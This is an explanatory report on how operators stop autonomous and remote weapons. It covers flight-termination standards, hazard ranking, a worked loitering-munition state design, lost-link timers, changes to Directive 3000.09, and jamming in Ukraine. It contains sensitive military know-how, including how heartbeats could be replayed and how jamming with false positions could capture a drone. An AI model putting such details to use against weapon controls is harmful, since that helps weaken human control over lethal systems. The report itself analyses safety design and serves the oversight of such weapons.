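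The distinction is fair, but an operator with 20 seconds to decide may not trust a later inquiry to accept it. The Army's board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to stop a missile. An operator who stops a correct interception and loses a ship or a barracks as a result could expect worse. If armies want operators to use a veto, they will have to protect operators who cancel an attack for good reasons and turn out to be wrong.

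## How are override and shut-down mechanisms built?

To stop a weapon, an operator needs a working control and a weapon that responds to it. An override is any act by which a person cancels or replaces what a weapon is doing. An abort ends only one engagement, while a shut-down prevents the weapon from attacking until someone reactivates it. Many weapons also have failsafes, which bring them to a less harmful state without a command when something breaks.

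Armies publish little about how these mechanisms work, but test ranges publish much more because a missile that goes astray during a test could land on a town. American ranges share the Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), known as RCC 319, on how to end the flight of a missile, rocket or drone that has gone wrong. Its requirements show what makes a shut-down mechanism dependable, though few weapons in combat could meet them all.

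### From fault to confirmation

A stop begins when someone or something detects a fault and a person or program decides to stop the weapon. The operator issues a stop command, and a link carries it to the weapon. The weapon authenticates the command by checking that it came from the operator, then carries it out, and the operator confirms the result.

A weapon can detect many of its own problems, such as a failing battery or a position outside its permitted area, but it can seldom detect that it has chosen the wrong target. If its software mistakes an ambulance for an armoured vehicle, all its internal measurements are normal, so somebody outside has to notice the mistake. Sensors can also fail without any sign, so RCC 319 requires at least two independent sources of position data for vehicles that decide by themselves when to end a flight.

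The decision to destroy a missile in flight depends on who has the authority and what they want. On American test ranges, the range's own safety staff operate the termination console, and the team testing the missile may not trigger it without their approval. The people who decide therefore have no stake in finishing the test. On a warship in combat, however, the captain who orders a launch is also responsible for stopping it.

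An operator can press the wrong control or say the wrong words when issuing the command. To guard against an accidental press, the Range Commanders Council splits the command in two, so that the receiver ignores a terminate command unless it has already processed a valid arm command. The extra step takes a moment, which matters more for a munition three seconds from its target than for a rocket miles from the nearest town.

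The signal then has to reach a vehicle that may be tumbling, with its antenna pointing the wrong way. RCC 319 requires the signal to be at least 12 decibels above the minimum for reliable operation, or about 16 times the power, in 95 percent of the directions around the vehicle. Authentication fails when a weapon accepts a forged command or rejects a real one, for example because someone loaded last week's codes. Such lapses do happen. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado had not loaded the codes for one of its identification checks.

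Most ranges accept a delay of up to 250 milliseconds between the command and the termination action. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers 75 metres in that time. Even a command that arrives may not have the intended effect. On the first full test flight of SpaceX's Starship rocket, in April 2023, the termination charges fired as planned, but the rocket held together for about 40 seconds more.

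A shut-down is hard to confirm because a vehicle stops sending data whether it has been destroyed or only its transmitter has broken. Public accounts differ about the second missile that the USS Gettysburg fired at a friendly fighter in 2024. The Washington Times (2025) reports that it "deactivated before impact". According to The War Zone, the pilot saw the missile's motor burn out before it passed one or two plane lengths behind the aircraft. Air Force Times adds that the crew saw the missile explode in the water. Neither of these longer accounts mentions an abort, so the missile probably missed.

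A stop fails if any one of the six steps fails. Suppose the two human steps, noticing and deciding, each succeed in time in 80 percent of mistaken attacks. If the four equipment steps each work 95 percent of the time, the operator would stop about 52 percent of those attacks. Perfect equipment would raise that to 64 percent, which still leaves more than a third of the mistaken attacks unstopped.

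### Controls for the operator

One of the simplest controls is a switch that the operator has to keep pressing. In one of the F-16 fighter's bombing modes, the pilot holds down the release button and the computer drops the bomb at the moment it has calculated. If the pilot lets go before then, the bomb stays on the aircraft, so the pilot remains in the loop until the release.

Such a switch works only if the operator lets go when something is wrong. Train drivers have a similar device, the dead man's pedal, which is meant to stop the train if the driver collapses. When a driver had a heart attack at Waterfall, south of Sydney, in 2003, the weight of the driver's legs kept the pedal down. The train sped on until it derailed, killing seven people. An operator on a long watch might also be tempted to tape the switch down.

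Crews of guns and missile batteries often stop firing on a spoken order, and its wording determines what happens to missiles already in flight. The *Intercept Procedures Textbook*, a Navy flight-training manual, defines "hold fire" as an emergency order to stop firing on a target, "to include destruction of any missiles in flight". After "cease fire", American air-defence crews stop launching but let missiles already in the air continue. If someone calls "cease fire" when a missile is heading for a friendly aircraft, a crew that follows the definition exactly will launch no more missiles but will let that one hit. "Abort" is a broader order, which in the *Multiservice Brevity Codes*, a list of radio terms that the American services share, can end an attack or a whole mission.

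A crew can stop some missiles without blowing them up. Most versions of the Standard Missile-2, the type the Gettysburg fired, home in on reflections of the firing ship's radar beam at the end of their flight. If the crew turns the beam off, the missile has no reflections to follow.

Patriot and Aegis crews can also switch the weapon out of automatic mode. This is milder than a shut-down because the weapon keeps tracking threats and can still fire with approval. However, the switch does not recall missiles in flight, and the crew must immediately take over work from the computer. Changing modes can also change what other controls do, as the 2003 loss of the F/A-18 showed. Designers could avoid this problem by giving each control the same effect in every mode.

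Slower munitions leave time for an abort in flight. The operator of a Switchblade loitering munition can "wave off" an attack during the approach, after which the munition climbs away and can attack again. A laser-guided missile such as Hellfire cannot climb away, but the crew guiding it can move the laser spot to empty ground and the missile will follow. The crew should choose that ground before firing, because the missile's ability to turn is limited in its last few seconds. In a crowded town there may be no empty ground within reach.

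Flight termination, used on test ranges, is the most drastic mechanism. RCC 319 requires it to be irrevocable. The system cuts the engine, breaks up a solid-fuel motor, or moves an aircraft's control surfaces so that the aircraft can no longer glide. The aim is for the debris to fall in a small area inside a zone the range has cleared. For aircraft, moving the control surfaces may be preferable to using explosives.

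The Space Shuttle's two solid rocket boosters carried a command destruct system. NASA's *Reliability Considerations for Launch Vehicle Command Destruct Systems* describes explosive charges that cut the motor case open along 70 percent of its length. When the shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, both boosters kept flying, and a range safety officer destroyed them by radio 37 seconds later.

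### Limits that work without an operator

Timers, boundaries and limits on the number of shots work even if nobody notices a fault. Physical limits are the most dependable. A gun loaded with 50 rounds cannot fire a 51st, but software meant to stop it at 50 may have a bug. A timer needs only a clock, while a boundary needs accurate position data. If the weapon's estimate of its position is off by two kilometres, the boundary it enforces will be off by the same distance.

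In October 1944, a torpedo with no built-in boundary on its movement circled back and sank USS Tang, the submarine that had launched it, killing 78 of the 87 people aboard. Later torpedoes have a device that shuts them down if they turn back towards the submarine that launched them. The device works without identifying the target because it measures only how far the torpedo has turned.

Some test vehicles carry a more elaborate version, in which an onboard computer compares the flight with stored rules and ends it if the vehicle breaks them. Under RCC 319, this computer may replace the human officer's radio command only with specific approval for each mission, vehicle and range. Ranges are cautious about letting a computer make this decision, even though stopping a flight by mistake usually destroys only a test vehicle.

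Other limits apply to munitions that stay dangerous after they miss. Self-destruction means the munition blows itself up. Self-neutralisation means a built-in mechanism makes it inoperable, and self-deactivation means it stops working because an essential part, such as a battery, has permanently run out. The shells of Centurion C-RAM, the land version of Phalanx, destroy themselves in the air if they miss, because they would otherwise fall on the base or a nearby town. Naval Phalanx fires solid rounds, which fall into the sea.

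Amended Protocol II, a 1996 treaty on mines and booby traps, limits failure rates for anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. No more than 10 percent of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up that deactivates it. With both mechanisms, no more than one activated mine in 1,000 may still work as a mine 120 days after it lands.

If an army scatters 10,000 such mines, up to 1,000 may remain after 30 days, and up to ten may still work after 120. In this worst case, the back-up has to disable 99 percent of the mines that the first mechanism misses. This is feasible because a mine deactivates once its battery dies, whereas self-destruction requires a working clock, detonator and battery. The 990 disabled mines still contain explosive, however, and someone clearing the field cannot tell from the outside which ten still work.

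The treaty sets no such rates for scattered anti-vehicle mines, which must have these mechanisms only to the extent feasible. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 does not cover mines and gives no failure rate for the autonomous weapons it covers. It requires an under secretary to oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

Self-destruct and self-disabling mechanisms may not work in the field as designed. The submunitions of the CBU-105, an American anti-armour dispenser, are supposed to destroy or disable themselves if they find no target, but Human Rights Watch found unexploded ones in Yemen in 2015.

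### Keeping the stop path separate

A stop button is of little use if its signal goes to a computer that has frozen. RCC 319 requires a termination system to have its own main power supply and to work whatever happens to the rest of the vehicle. A drone with an autopilot needs a separate termination receiver as well as a termination command in its ordinary control link. The separate receiver takes priority, and the ordinary link must not be able to override it.

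The system must also have no single point of failure, meaning a part whose breakdown alone would prevent a termination or cause a dangerous one. Designers usually install two of each critical part and mount them apart so that one impact or fire does not destroy both. Each shuttle booster had two command receivers and two detonators, but only one safe-and-arm device, which keeps the explosives from firing early. The Range Commanders Council makes exceptions for simple parts such as antennas.

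Two units also give twice as many chances of a false alarm. The council therefore lets designers connect them so that neither ends the flight because of lost power or a lost signal while the other is working normally. A direct order to terminate still works through either unit. If each unit has a false alarm on one flight in 1,000, and the alarms are independent, both have one on the same flight once in a million flights. But connecting the units gives no protection when jamming or a shared design fault affects both at once.

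Proving that a shut-down mechanism will work is difficult. RCC 319 requires a predicted reliability of at least 0.999 with 95 percent confidence. To show this by testing alone, engineers would need about 3,000 successful terminations in a row. Each full test destroys the vehicle, so they rely instead on design rules, component tests and pre-flight checks. Engineers building a shut-down mechanism for a missile would have the same problem.

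Operators should be able to see whether the stop is working before they need it. A vehicle on a test range sends back the strength of the command signal, the state of each battery, whether the system is armed, and whether its failsafe is switched on. It reports fast-changing values at least 100 times a second. For weapons, the Department of Defense requires "transparent feedback on system status" and an interface that makes clear which actions the operator must perform and which the system will. Such an interface might have warned Patriot's tactical director in 2003 that readying the launchers would start an attack.

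A software update can break a weapon's stop function. Directive 3000.09 requires testers to check after each change that critical safety features have not degraded, and to look for any new operating states the weapon can enter. On test ranges, a change to the termination software must pass the same independent checks as the original, and the software may not have hidden features.

These checks take time, but commanders want quick updates. The directive also requires proof before fielding that engineers can reprogram a weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Designers can ease this conflict by keeping the stop software small and separate, so that a new target-recognition program does not alter it. Testers would still have to check the connection between the two, since a program that floods a shared data link could delay a stop command.

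### How engineers rank hazards

Engineers rank possible failures because they cannot give them all the same attention. The Pentagon's method is in *MIL-STD-882E*, a 2012 system-safety standard that Directive 3000.09 applies to autonomous weapons. Gill's (2012) conference briefing on the standard outlines its three main tables, which list categories of severity, levels of probability, and the level of risk for each combination of the two.

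The four severity categories run from "catastrophic", which includes any death, to "negligible". The probability levels run from "frequent" to "improbable", with a further level for hazards that engineers have eliminated. A catastrophic hazard is a high risk if it is "occasional", a serious risk if "remote" and a medium risk if "improbable". Medium is the lowest rating it can receive unless engineers eliminate the hazard.

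Suppose a munition would attack a friendly vehicle once in 200 flights if nobody could stop it. Under the standard's sample probability ranges, this catastrophic hazard is "occasional", which makes it a high risk. An abort that works 19 times out of 20 reduces the rate to once in 4,000 flights, which is "remote" and a serious risk. The hazard would be "improbable" only if it happened less than once in a million flights, and an abort that depends on a person could hardly achieve that.

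Software needs different treatment because engineers have no good way to estimate how often it will fail. *MIL-STD-882E* ranks software by how much control it has over a hazard. Software in the top category can cause harm with no chance for anything else to intervene. An independent stop that works in time can move the software down one category. But if the hazard could kill someone, both categories require the most thorough checks, so a stop button does not justify testing the rest of the weapon less.

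The standard also ranks the remedies for a hazard. Designers should first try to eliminate the hazard or reduce it through the design itself, then use safety devices, then warnings, and finally procedures and training. By this logic, a smaller warhead that can still do the job is better than an abort that relies on an alert operator. According to Hall, all munitions that the American services might use in joint operations also need a joint safety review.

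An engineer who applies this method to stopping mechanisms and follows its tables closely could give too little weight to false stops. The method ranks accidents, and an enemy sinking a ship whose gun has wrongly shut down is arguably not an accident.

### What a stop can cost

A false stop on a test range may destroy an expensive missile, which RCC 319 allows for if the owner accepts the risk and the public is safe. On a warship, however, a false stop could leave the crew without a defence.

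The danger of a false stop depends on when it happens. Suppose a ship's gun shuts down by mistake for two minutes once in every 1,000 hours, and the ship faces a single one-minute attack in that time. If the timing is random, the chance that the two overlap is about one in 20,000. But false stops may be more likely during an attack, when the radar is picking up missiles, decoys and debris that could confuse a fault monitor. If one raid in ten triggers the monitor, the ship is much worse off. Testers would miss this problem if they tried the monitor only when there was little for the radar to track.

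For a defensive gun, a short pause that the crew can reverse is therefore better than a permanent shut-down. A permanent shut-down is easier to justify for an attacking loitering munition, because stopping one by mistake usually wastes only that munition.

An aircraft that is shut down in flight can hurt people where it comes down. Test ranges clear the ground beforehand, but armies seldom can. A 15-kilogram munition that falls from a height of one kilometre can kill someone even if its warhead does not explode. Ending the flight at once may be the least harmful response over open sea, but over a city it may be safer to disable the warhead and fly on to open ground. A vehicle with people aboard needs a delay between engine shut-down and destruction so that they can escape, and RCC 319 provides for one.

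A remote stop also gives an enemy something to attack. Hall warns that a successful cyberattack could disable an autonomous weapon or, at worst, take control of it. This risk is probably one reason American intercontinental missiles carry termination systems on test flights but not when deployed with nuclear warheads. The physicist Sherman Frankel argued in 1990 for adding them to deployed missiles, so that a government could destroy one launched by mistake. The main objection is that an enemy who learned the command might be able to disarm the whole force.

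The objection is strongest for a nuclear deterrent, where a single secret could affect every missile, and weaker for a munition that has its own codes and flies for 40 minutes. Designers can also limit what a stop command can do. If it can only make the weapon less dangerous, an enemy gains much less by forging it than by forging one that redirects the weapon to a new target.

### A worked design

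In a variation on the earlier example, a brigade sends a loitering munition over a valley to find enemy armour, this time with a human in the loop. The munition has two computers. The mission computer flies the munition and recognises vehicles. The safety controller is much simpler and has its own battery, command receiver and position sensors. It also controls the switch that arms the warhead, so the mission computer can request an attack but cannot arm the warhead by itself.

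The munition is always in one of seven states.

| State | What the munition does | Warhead | What moves it to another state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Waits on the ground | Disarmed | To Transit when the operator launches it and its sensors confirm the launch |
| Transit | Flies to the search area | Disarmed | To Search when it is inside the area and the time window; to Recover if the operator recalls it or the link fails |
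| Search | Looks for armoured vehicles | Disarmed | To Request when it finds a match; to Recover if time runs out, the operator recalls it or the link fails |
| Request | Circles and sends a picture | Disarmed | To Attack if the operator approves and holds down the consent switch; to Search if the operator refuses or does not answer within 60 seconds; to Recover as in Search |
| Attack | Dives on the target | Armed | To Search if the operator lets go or the link fails and there is room to climb away; to Ended if there is no room |
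| Recover | Flies to a landing place that planners have checked | Disarmed | To Safe once it has landed and the crew has secured it |
| Ended | Cuts its motor and comes down steeply | Permanently disarmed | Nothing |

The safety controller can also move the munition from any of the five flying states to Ended. It does so if the munition crosses an outer boundary, the mission computer stops responding, or the operator sends two orders, first to arm the termination system and then to terminate. Planners draw the outer boundary so that the munition would come down on open ground.

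At Request, a person reviews the weapon's status and decides whether it should stop, continue or change its plan. CNAS recommends intermediate points of this kind where feasible. While the munition dives, it keeps checking for the signal from the consent switch, and it treats a lost signal as if the operator had let go of the switch. An enemy could therefore save a tank by jamming the signal, and an army that finds this unacceptable would choose a different response to a lost link.

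Suppose the dive starts 900 metres from the target, at 60 metres a second, so that it lasts 15 seconds. If a bus drives into view, the operator needs two seconds to notice it and two more to let go of the switch. The munition then takes one second to respond and two more to climb away. If the bus appears with more than seven seconds left, the munition can climb away. With between five and seven seconds left, the safety controller can only disarm the warhead, and the munition still hits the ground at over 200 kilometres an hour. If the bus appears in the last five seconds, which is a third of the dive, the operator cannot react in time to stop the attack.

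Directive 3000.09 calls the full list of permitted changes the "state transition matrix". There are 42 possible changes between the seven states, and this design permits 15 of them. After each software update, testers should confirm that those 15 still work and try to force the other 27. The most important of the 27 to test are the five that would take the munition into Attack from a state other than Request, because each would arm the warhead without the operator's approval.

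## What should a weapon do when its communication link is lost?

Lost link means that operator and weapon can no longer exchange data. Designers and crews have to choose the weapon's response before launch, because nobody can send it new instructions once the link is lost. The munition in the worked design breaks off its attack, so an enemy can save a tank by jamming the link. If the munition carried on instead, the operator could not stop it when a bus drove into view.

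### How a weapon detects the loss

A weapon can detect a lost link only from the absence of messages. The control station therefore sends a short message, called a heartbeat, at regular intervals, and each one restarts a timer on the weapon. If the timer runs out, the weapon's software treats the link as lost and starts the response that the crew loaded before launch. The default timer for the ground station's heartbeat is five seconds in ArduPilot, open-source autopilot software for small drones, and ten seconds in PX4, a rival program.

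A weapon that loses its link cannot tell from the silence alone what went wrong, because jamming, a hill, a flat battery in the control station or a dead operator could each cause it. Some receivers can narrow down the cause, since strong radio noise with no readable message suggests jamming, while a signal that fades slowly suggests distance. An abrupt silence remains ambiguous, so the weapon's response has to be tolerable whatever the cause.

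A link can also fail in only one direction. Commands travel up to the weapon and pictures travel down, often on different frequencies. If the downward half fails, heartbeats keep arriving and the timer never runs out, although the operator is looking at a frozen picture. Designers can catch this by putting the number of the last picture received into each heartbeat. If that number stops rising, new pictures are no longer reaching the operator. Each heartbeat also needs a code that changes every time, or an enemy could record one and replay it to keep the weapon behaving as if someone were watching.

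### How long to wait

A single missed heartbeat is weak evidence that the link is lost. Suppose the station sends one heartbeat a second and one in 20 goes missing at random. Three in a row will then go missing about once every two hours of flight, and five in a row about once every 900 hours. Real gaps tend to last longer, because a wing blocking the antenna in a banked turn, or a ridge between the aircraft and the station, can block several heartbeats in a row.

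With a long timer, the weapon can wait out these gaps, but it keeps moving while it waits. At 40 metres a second, it travels 1.2 kilometres without control before a 30-second timer runs out. The table uses invented dropout rates for a munition on a long flight, with dropouts occurring at random: on average, three of more than three seconds, 0.5 of more than ten seconds and 0.02 of more than 30 seconds.

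| Timer | Distance flown before the response starts | Chance that a dropout ends the mission |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 120 metres | 95% |
| 10 seconds | 400 metres | 39% |
| 30 seconds | 1.2 kilometres | 2% |

How dangerous those 1.2 kilometres are depends on what the weapon may do while flying them. With a human in the loop, the munition cannot start an attack, because no approval can reach it. A munition with a human on the loop can attack unless the operator vetoes it. If it allows 20 seconds for a veto but waits 30 seconds before declaring the link lost, it can find a target, count down and attack within those 30 seconds, while its software still treats the operator as present.

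Two timers solve much of this problem. When the first runs out, after a second or two, the weapon freezes any countdown and blocks new attacks. When the second runs out, after perhaps 30 seconds, the weapon ends the mission. A brief dropout then delays the mission by a few seconds instead of ending it. When the link returns, the crew should have to confirm any earlier approval before the weapon acts on it, since the scene may have changed.

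This doesn't work in the final dive, because a munition diving at 60 metres a second cannot pause and a 30-second timer would outlast a 15-second dive. Designers need a separate rule for the dive, under which the munition either continues or aborts almost as soon as the signal fails.

### What the weapon can do next

The seven main responses differ in whom they endanger and what the user loses. The last column matters because jamming often affects satellite navigation as well. Navigation signals travel some 20,000 kilometres from the satellites and arrive very weak.

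| Response | Danger to bystanders | Military cost | If satellite navigation fails too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return | Usually low, but an armed aircraft may cross civil or friendly airspace | The mission, though the weapon survives | It may miss the landing place by kilometres |
| Loiter | Low until the fuel runs out | Time, and exposure to enemy fire | Wind can carry it out of its holding area |
| Land | Depends on what is below; a live warhead may remain on the ground | Often the weapon, which the enemy may recover | It cannot reach a chosen site |
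| Disarm | Impact without an explosion | The attack, and usually the weapon | It may come down anywhere within range |
| Self-destruct | Falling debris and fragments | The weapon, but the enemy recovers less | Nobody can be sure what lies below |
| Finish an approved attack | Grows with the time since approval | Small if the link fails late | Little effect if a camera tracks the target; serious if the weapon flies to coordinates |
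| Search for new targets | Highest, because nobody can correct a wrong identification | Lowest | It may search the wrong area |

Returning to base is often the safest response for an unarmed aircraft over empty country, but it depends more on accurate navigation than any other response. An aircraft 30 kilometres from home needs about 12 minutes to get back at 40 metres a second. Without satellite positioning, an unmeasured crosswind of five metres a second would push it almost four kilometres off course. False positioning signals can be more dangerous than missing ones. After Iran captured an American RQ-170 reconnaissance drone in December 2011, an Iranian engineer told a newspaper that his side had jammed the drone's link and then fed it false positions, so that it landed in Iran instead of at its home base. American officials blamed a malfunction, and the public evidence does not show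 which account is correct.

The return program can also fail on its own. In August 2010, a US Navy MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unarmed helicopter drone, lost its link during a test flight in Maryland. A software fault kept it from turning back as it should have, and it flew on for 23 miles and entered the restricted airspace around Washington before operators regained control. A year earlier, an armed American Reaper drone had stopped responding over Afghanistan. A US Air Force fighter shot it down before it could leave the country, but few armies could count on having a fighter near every stray munition.

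Designers can put the responses in sequence. A drone might first climb, because height often restores the link. Over flat ground, the radio horizon of a ground-level antenna is about 13 kilometres away for a drone at ten metres and about 41 kilometres away for one at 100 metres. If climbing fails, the drone could circle for two minutes and then go home. If its position becomes too uncertain to navigate home, it could disarm its warhead and come down. However, climbing makes the drone easier to shoot, and circling uses fuel it may need for the return.

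What a weapon should do when it loses its link depends as much on its role as on its navigation. If a gun protecting an uncrewed boat disarmed every time the link failed, the boat would be defenceless, and an enemy planning a raid would jam the link first. A munition with a small warhead can safely disarm and crash over open farmland but can do neither safely over a town, so planners who expect jamming there may have to choose another weapon.

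### The one-hour rule of 1907

Governments made rules for weapons that leave their users' control long before weapons had radio links. Hague Convention VIII, a 1907 treaty on naval mines that explode when a ship touches them, forbids unanchored mines unless they become harmless within an hour of leaving their users' control. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose from their moorings, and torpedoes must do so once they have missed.

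The treaty is stricter about drifting mines than anchored ones. An anchored mine may remain dangerous after its users have left, but they must do their utmost to make it harmless within a limited time. If they stop watching it, they must also warn shipping of the danger zone as soon as military needs permit. If the mine starts to drift, it must become harmless immediately. The same reasoning applies to weapons that have lost their link, because a weapon that stays in a known place threatens fewer people than one that moves.

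The one-hour limit is less suitable for aircraft. A current of one metre a second carries a drifting mine 3.6 kilometres in an hour, while a munition flying at 40 metres a second could cover 144 kilometres. A similar rule for aircraft would need a limit of a minute or two to confine the danger to a comparable area.

The convention has been weak as law. It applies only if every country fighting in the war is a party to it, and it let countries without suitable mines keep using old ones while converting them "as soon as possible". It also doesn't cover modern influence mines, which react to a ship's magnetism, sound or pressure. *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, an article from the US Naval War College, concludes that the convention has never strictly applied in any war since 1907 but has still influenced customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states through their practice. For drones, it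 is at most a precedent, in that governments that considered it impossible to ban a weapon still agreed to require a failsafe for when control ends.

### The clause that left Directive 3000.09

When the US Department of Defense (2012) first issued Directive 3000.09, it included a sentence about semi-autonomous weapons on board unmanned platforms or integrated with them. If communications degraded or failed, these weapons were not to "autonomously select and engage" targets or target groups that an authorised human operator had not already selected. The 2023 version has no such sentence.

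| Version | Sentence on lost communications | General duty |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | Yes | Complete engagements in a time consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions; otherwise end them or seek operator input |
| May 2017 (Change 1) | Yes, unchanged | Unchanged |
| January 2023 | No | Adds geographic area and other constraints; otherwise end the engagement or obtain operator input |

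The old clause covered only semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms. It allowed a drone that had lost its link to finish an attack on a target or group of targets its operator had already chosen. It did not completely ban weapons that would choose their own targets after losing the link, because the Department of Defense's 2012 rules allowed a weapon outside the standard categories to go ahead if three senior officials approved it.

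Under the 2023 text, a weapon with any autonomous mode counts as autonomous, which leads to much the same result. A drone designed to search for new targets once its link fails has such a mode, so it needs senior approval unless an exemption covers it. On this reading, the deleted sentence was largely redundant.

The directive's old wording was easier to test. Testers could cut the link and check that the weapon attacked nothing the operator had not selected. The new rule covers only modes in which the designers intend the weapon to act autonomously. Suppose a drone's link fails while it is tracking an approved tank, and its software switches to a tractor that crosses in front. Nobody intended the switch, so it does not count as an autonomous mode and the new rule does not apply. The directive would treat the switch as a failure, and the Department of Defense lists jamming and "communications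 degradation" among the causes of failure. But it requires developers to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", which is a matter of degree.

The general duty does not fully replace the clause either. A weapon with no link cannot get operator input, so it has to stop if it overruns its intended time or area. But the duty applies only when the weapon strays from what the commander and operator intended. If they meant it to search a valley alone for an hour, it may satisfy the duty without a link.

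Officials and commentators have said little publicly about the missing sentence. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office prepared the new text, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change" and that one aim was clearer language (Breaking Defense, 2023). Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, also saw the rewrite more as clarification than as substantial change. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, presents the new version in his commentary *NOTEWORTHY* (2023) as the first major policy update since then.

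An unnamed official explained other edits in the 2023 text, according to a critical review by Human Rights Watch. The official attributed the change from "shall" to "will" to the department's style guide, and said that a reference to loss of "control" was removed for "technical accuracy" and because people had asked how control differed from judgment. Neither the review nor Horowitz's 2025 article on the directive discusses the lost-communications sentence.

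That article does offer a possible motive. Horowitz writes that the war in Ukraine had shown the need for weapons with AI because electronic warfare can disrupt remotely piloted ones, and he lists this as one reason for an update. Drafters who held that view may have disliked a sentence that readers could mistake for a ban on autonomous operation during jamming. Redundancy is the simpler explanation, and both may be true.

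The update President Trump ordered in June 2026 may change the wording again. It was due by early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, but no new text appeared to be public by early December. The Pentagon could restore the old protection with a single sentence, which could also cover autonomous weapons.

### Weapons under jamming

Ukraine has become the main testing ground for lost-link responses because both armies jam constantly. Operators control many small attack drones by radio, and the vehicles they target often carry jammers, so interference is worst in the last few hundred metres of the flight. A drone may also lose its signal as it dives behind trees or below the radio horizon. The link is therefore most likely to fail just after the operator has chosen a target.

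One answer is to replace the radio link with an optical fibre, which radio jammers cannot affect. Russian forces brought fibre-optic drones into use in 2024, and Ukraine followed. The drone unreels a thin glass fibre behind it that carries commands and pictures as light. The operator keeps a clear picture until impact and can turn the drone away at the last moment. The spool's weight leaves less capacity for a warhead, and the length of the fibre limits the range. The fibre can also snag or snap, and the link is then lost. Submarines have long guided torpedoes in a similar way. The American Mark 48 torpedo trails a guidance wire, and if the wire breaks, the torpedo continues searching with its own sonar.

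The other answer is terminal guidance. The operator marks a target on the screen, and software on the drone follows that part of the image even if the signal is lost. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation had raised the share of Ukrainian attack drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. If that is even roughly right, programming a drone to abort whenever its link fails would waste most flights. Terminal guidance can also be more humane, because a drone without it may crash wherever it is heading when it loses its link.

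In Operation Spiderweb, on June 1, 2025, Ukraine launched quadcopters from trucks deep inside Russia at bombers parked on airfields. According to Just Security, the drones could keep flying without a signal and could also identify and prioritise targets within the groups that operators had selected. The conditions suited this unusually well, because parked bombers can't scatter within a few minutes and look like little else, and few civilians are on military runways. The number of drones that completed their attacks without a link is not public.

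Russia's V2U drone appears to operate without operator approval. Its sensors and software reportedly let it find its own targets where radio control is impossible. The claim that it is autonomous comes from Ukrainian intelligence, which had wreckage to examine but belongs to a party to the war. The drone that struck the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 is stronger evidence of autonomy, because it had no antenna and therefore no communication link. Its users had in effect chosen the response "search for new targets" for the whole flight.

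The evidence from Libya is thinner. The United Nations report's description of Kargu-2 attacks there in 2020, without a data connection, fits either a drone that pursues a target its operator has already marked, as a Switchblade 600 could, or one that searches for targets by itself. Only the first would have complied with the American clause of 2012. The report therefore cannot establish whether the first autonomous attack on people took place in Libya, though flight logs might if they still exist.

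Underwater vehicles are normally out of contact. Sound travels through seawater at about 1,500 metres a second, so a message takes ten seconds to cross 15 kilometres and a reply takes ten more, and sending either one can give away the vehicle's position. A 30-second timer for declaring the link lost would run out almost immediately. Operators can instead schedule contacts, for example by having the vehicle raise an antenna every 12 hours, and treat a missed contact as a lost link. At two metres a second, the vehicle travels about 86 kilometres between scheduled contacts.

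Unarmed survey vehicles commonly respond to trouble by dropping a weight and floating to the surface, where a ship can collect them. An armed vehicle that did this would endanger shipping, and the enemy could capture it. If it instead disarmed its warhead and sank, ships would be protected but the vehicle would be lost. A planner who rejects both options has to rely on limits set before departure, much as CAPTOR's users did, although CAPTOR had the advantage of being anchored in place.

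### Does jamming justify autonomy?

The military argument for letting weapons keep operating without a link is that an opponent could otherwise disable the whole arsenal with jamming transmitters, which are cheaper than missiles. China, for example, would try to cut communications across the western Pacific from the first hours of a war. Horowitz therefore calls autonomous weapons "increasingly critical" for a force that expects to fight without reliable communications. Making weapons stop might also be worse for civilians, if commanders who lost their precise weapons turned to massed artillery.

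On the other hand, jamming cuts off the operator when the operator's knowledge is most likely to be out of date. Heavy jamming usually accompanies heavy fighting, when vehicles move, people flee and front lines shift. The operator cannot send the weapon updates about these changes. The weapon's estimate of its own position may also be wrong, so the boundary meant to contain it may be in the wrong place. One jammer can cause these problems for many weapons at once.

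Critics also reject the premise that a weapon must always have something useful to do. The 2023 directive specifies that minimising failures does not mean "never engaging targets". Human Rights Watch replies that this may be the right outcome for a weapon without meaningful human control. The group would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, as well as any weapon that by its nature selects and engages targets without such control, and would regulate all other autonomous weapons. A drone that normally has an operator but hunts vehicles on its own when jammed would be hard to classify, because it lacks human control only some of the time.

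An enemy who can jam the link can choose when the lost-link response begins. If the weapon is set to return home, jamming becomes an easy defence. If it is set to search for new targets, the enemy can turn a supervised weapon into an unsupervised one, perhaps beside a refugee convoy or a neutral ship. Users should therefore load only responses that they would accept an enemy triggering. Returning home is acceptable if the weapon is one of many, but free search over land rarely is.

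Horowitz's example, an air-to-air missile that nobody can override after launch, is easier to accept than the general claim. Such a missile flies for about a minute, through air that a pilot has just examined. Horowitz adds that autonomy is easier to envision the "cleaner" the battlefield is. The argument is weakest for a munition that roams over farmland for two hours, because jamming gives the user a reason to want autonomy but doesn't make the software better at telling a tractor from a gun carrier.

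Fibre-optic drones weaken the claim that jamming makes autonomy necessary, because they show that an army can sometimes keep an operator in control despite jamming. But they work only at short range, and a cable cannot span the Philippine Sea. A ship there that transmits to its drones instead may reveal its position and be destroyed.

### Finishing only what someone approved

Under the old American clause, a weapon that loses its link may finish attacks an operator has approved but may not start others. This is a middle course between abandoning every attack and letting the weapon choose its own targets. The rule saves more attacks when links fail after approval. Suppose 100 munitions set out and 60 lose their links. If the enemy's jammers are on the target vehicles, perhaps 50 of the 60 lose contact after approval. A force that always breaks off then makes 40 attacks, and one that finishes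 approved attacks makes 90. If jamming covers the whole search area, perhaps only ten of the 60 have an approved target when they lose contact, and the second force makes 50 attacks.

In the first case, free search could add at most ten attacks to the 90, which is little benefit for the extra risk, but in the second it could add 50. The middle course therefore suits the Ukrainian front, where jamming is concentrated around targets, better than it suits a long flight over the Pacific.

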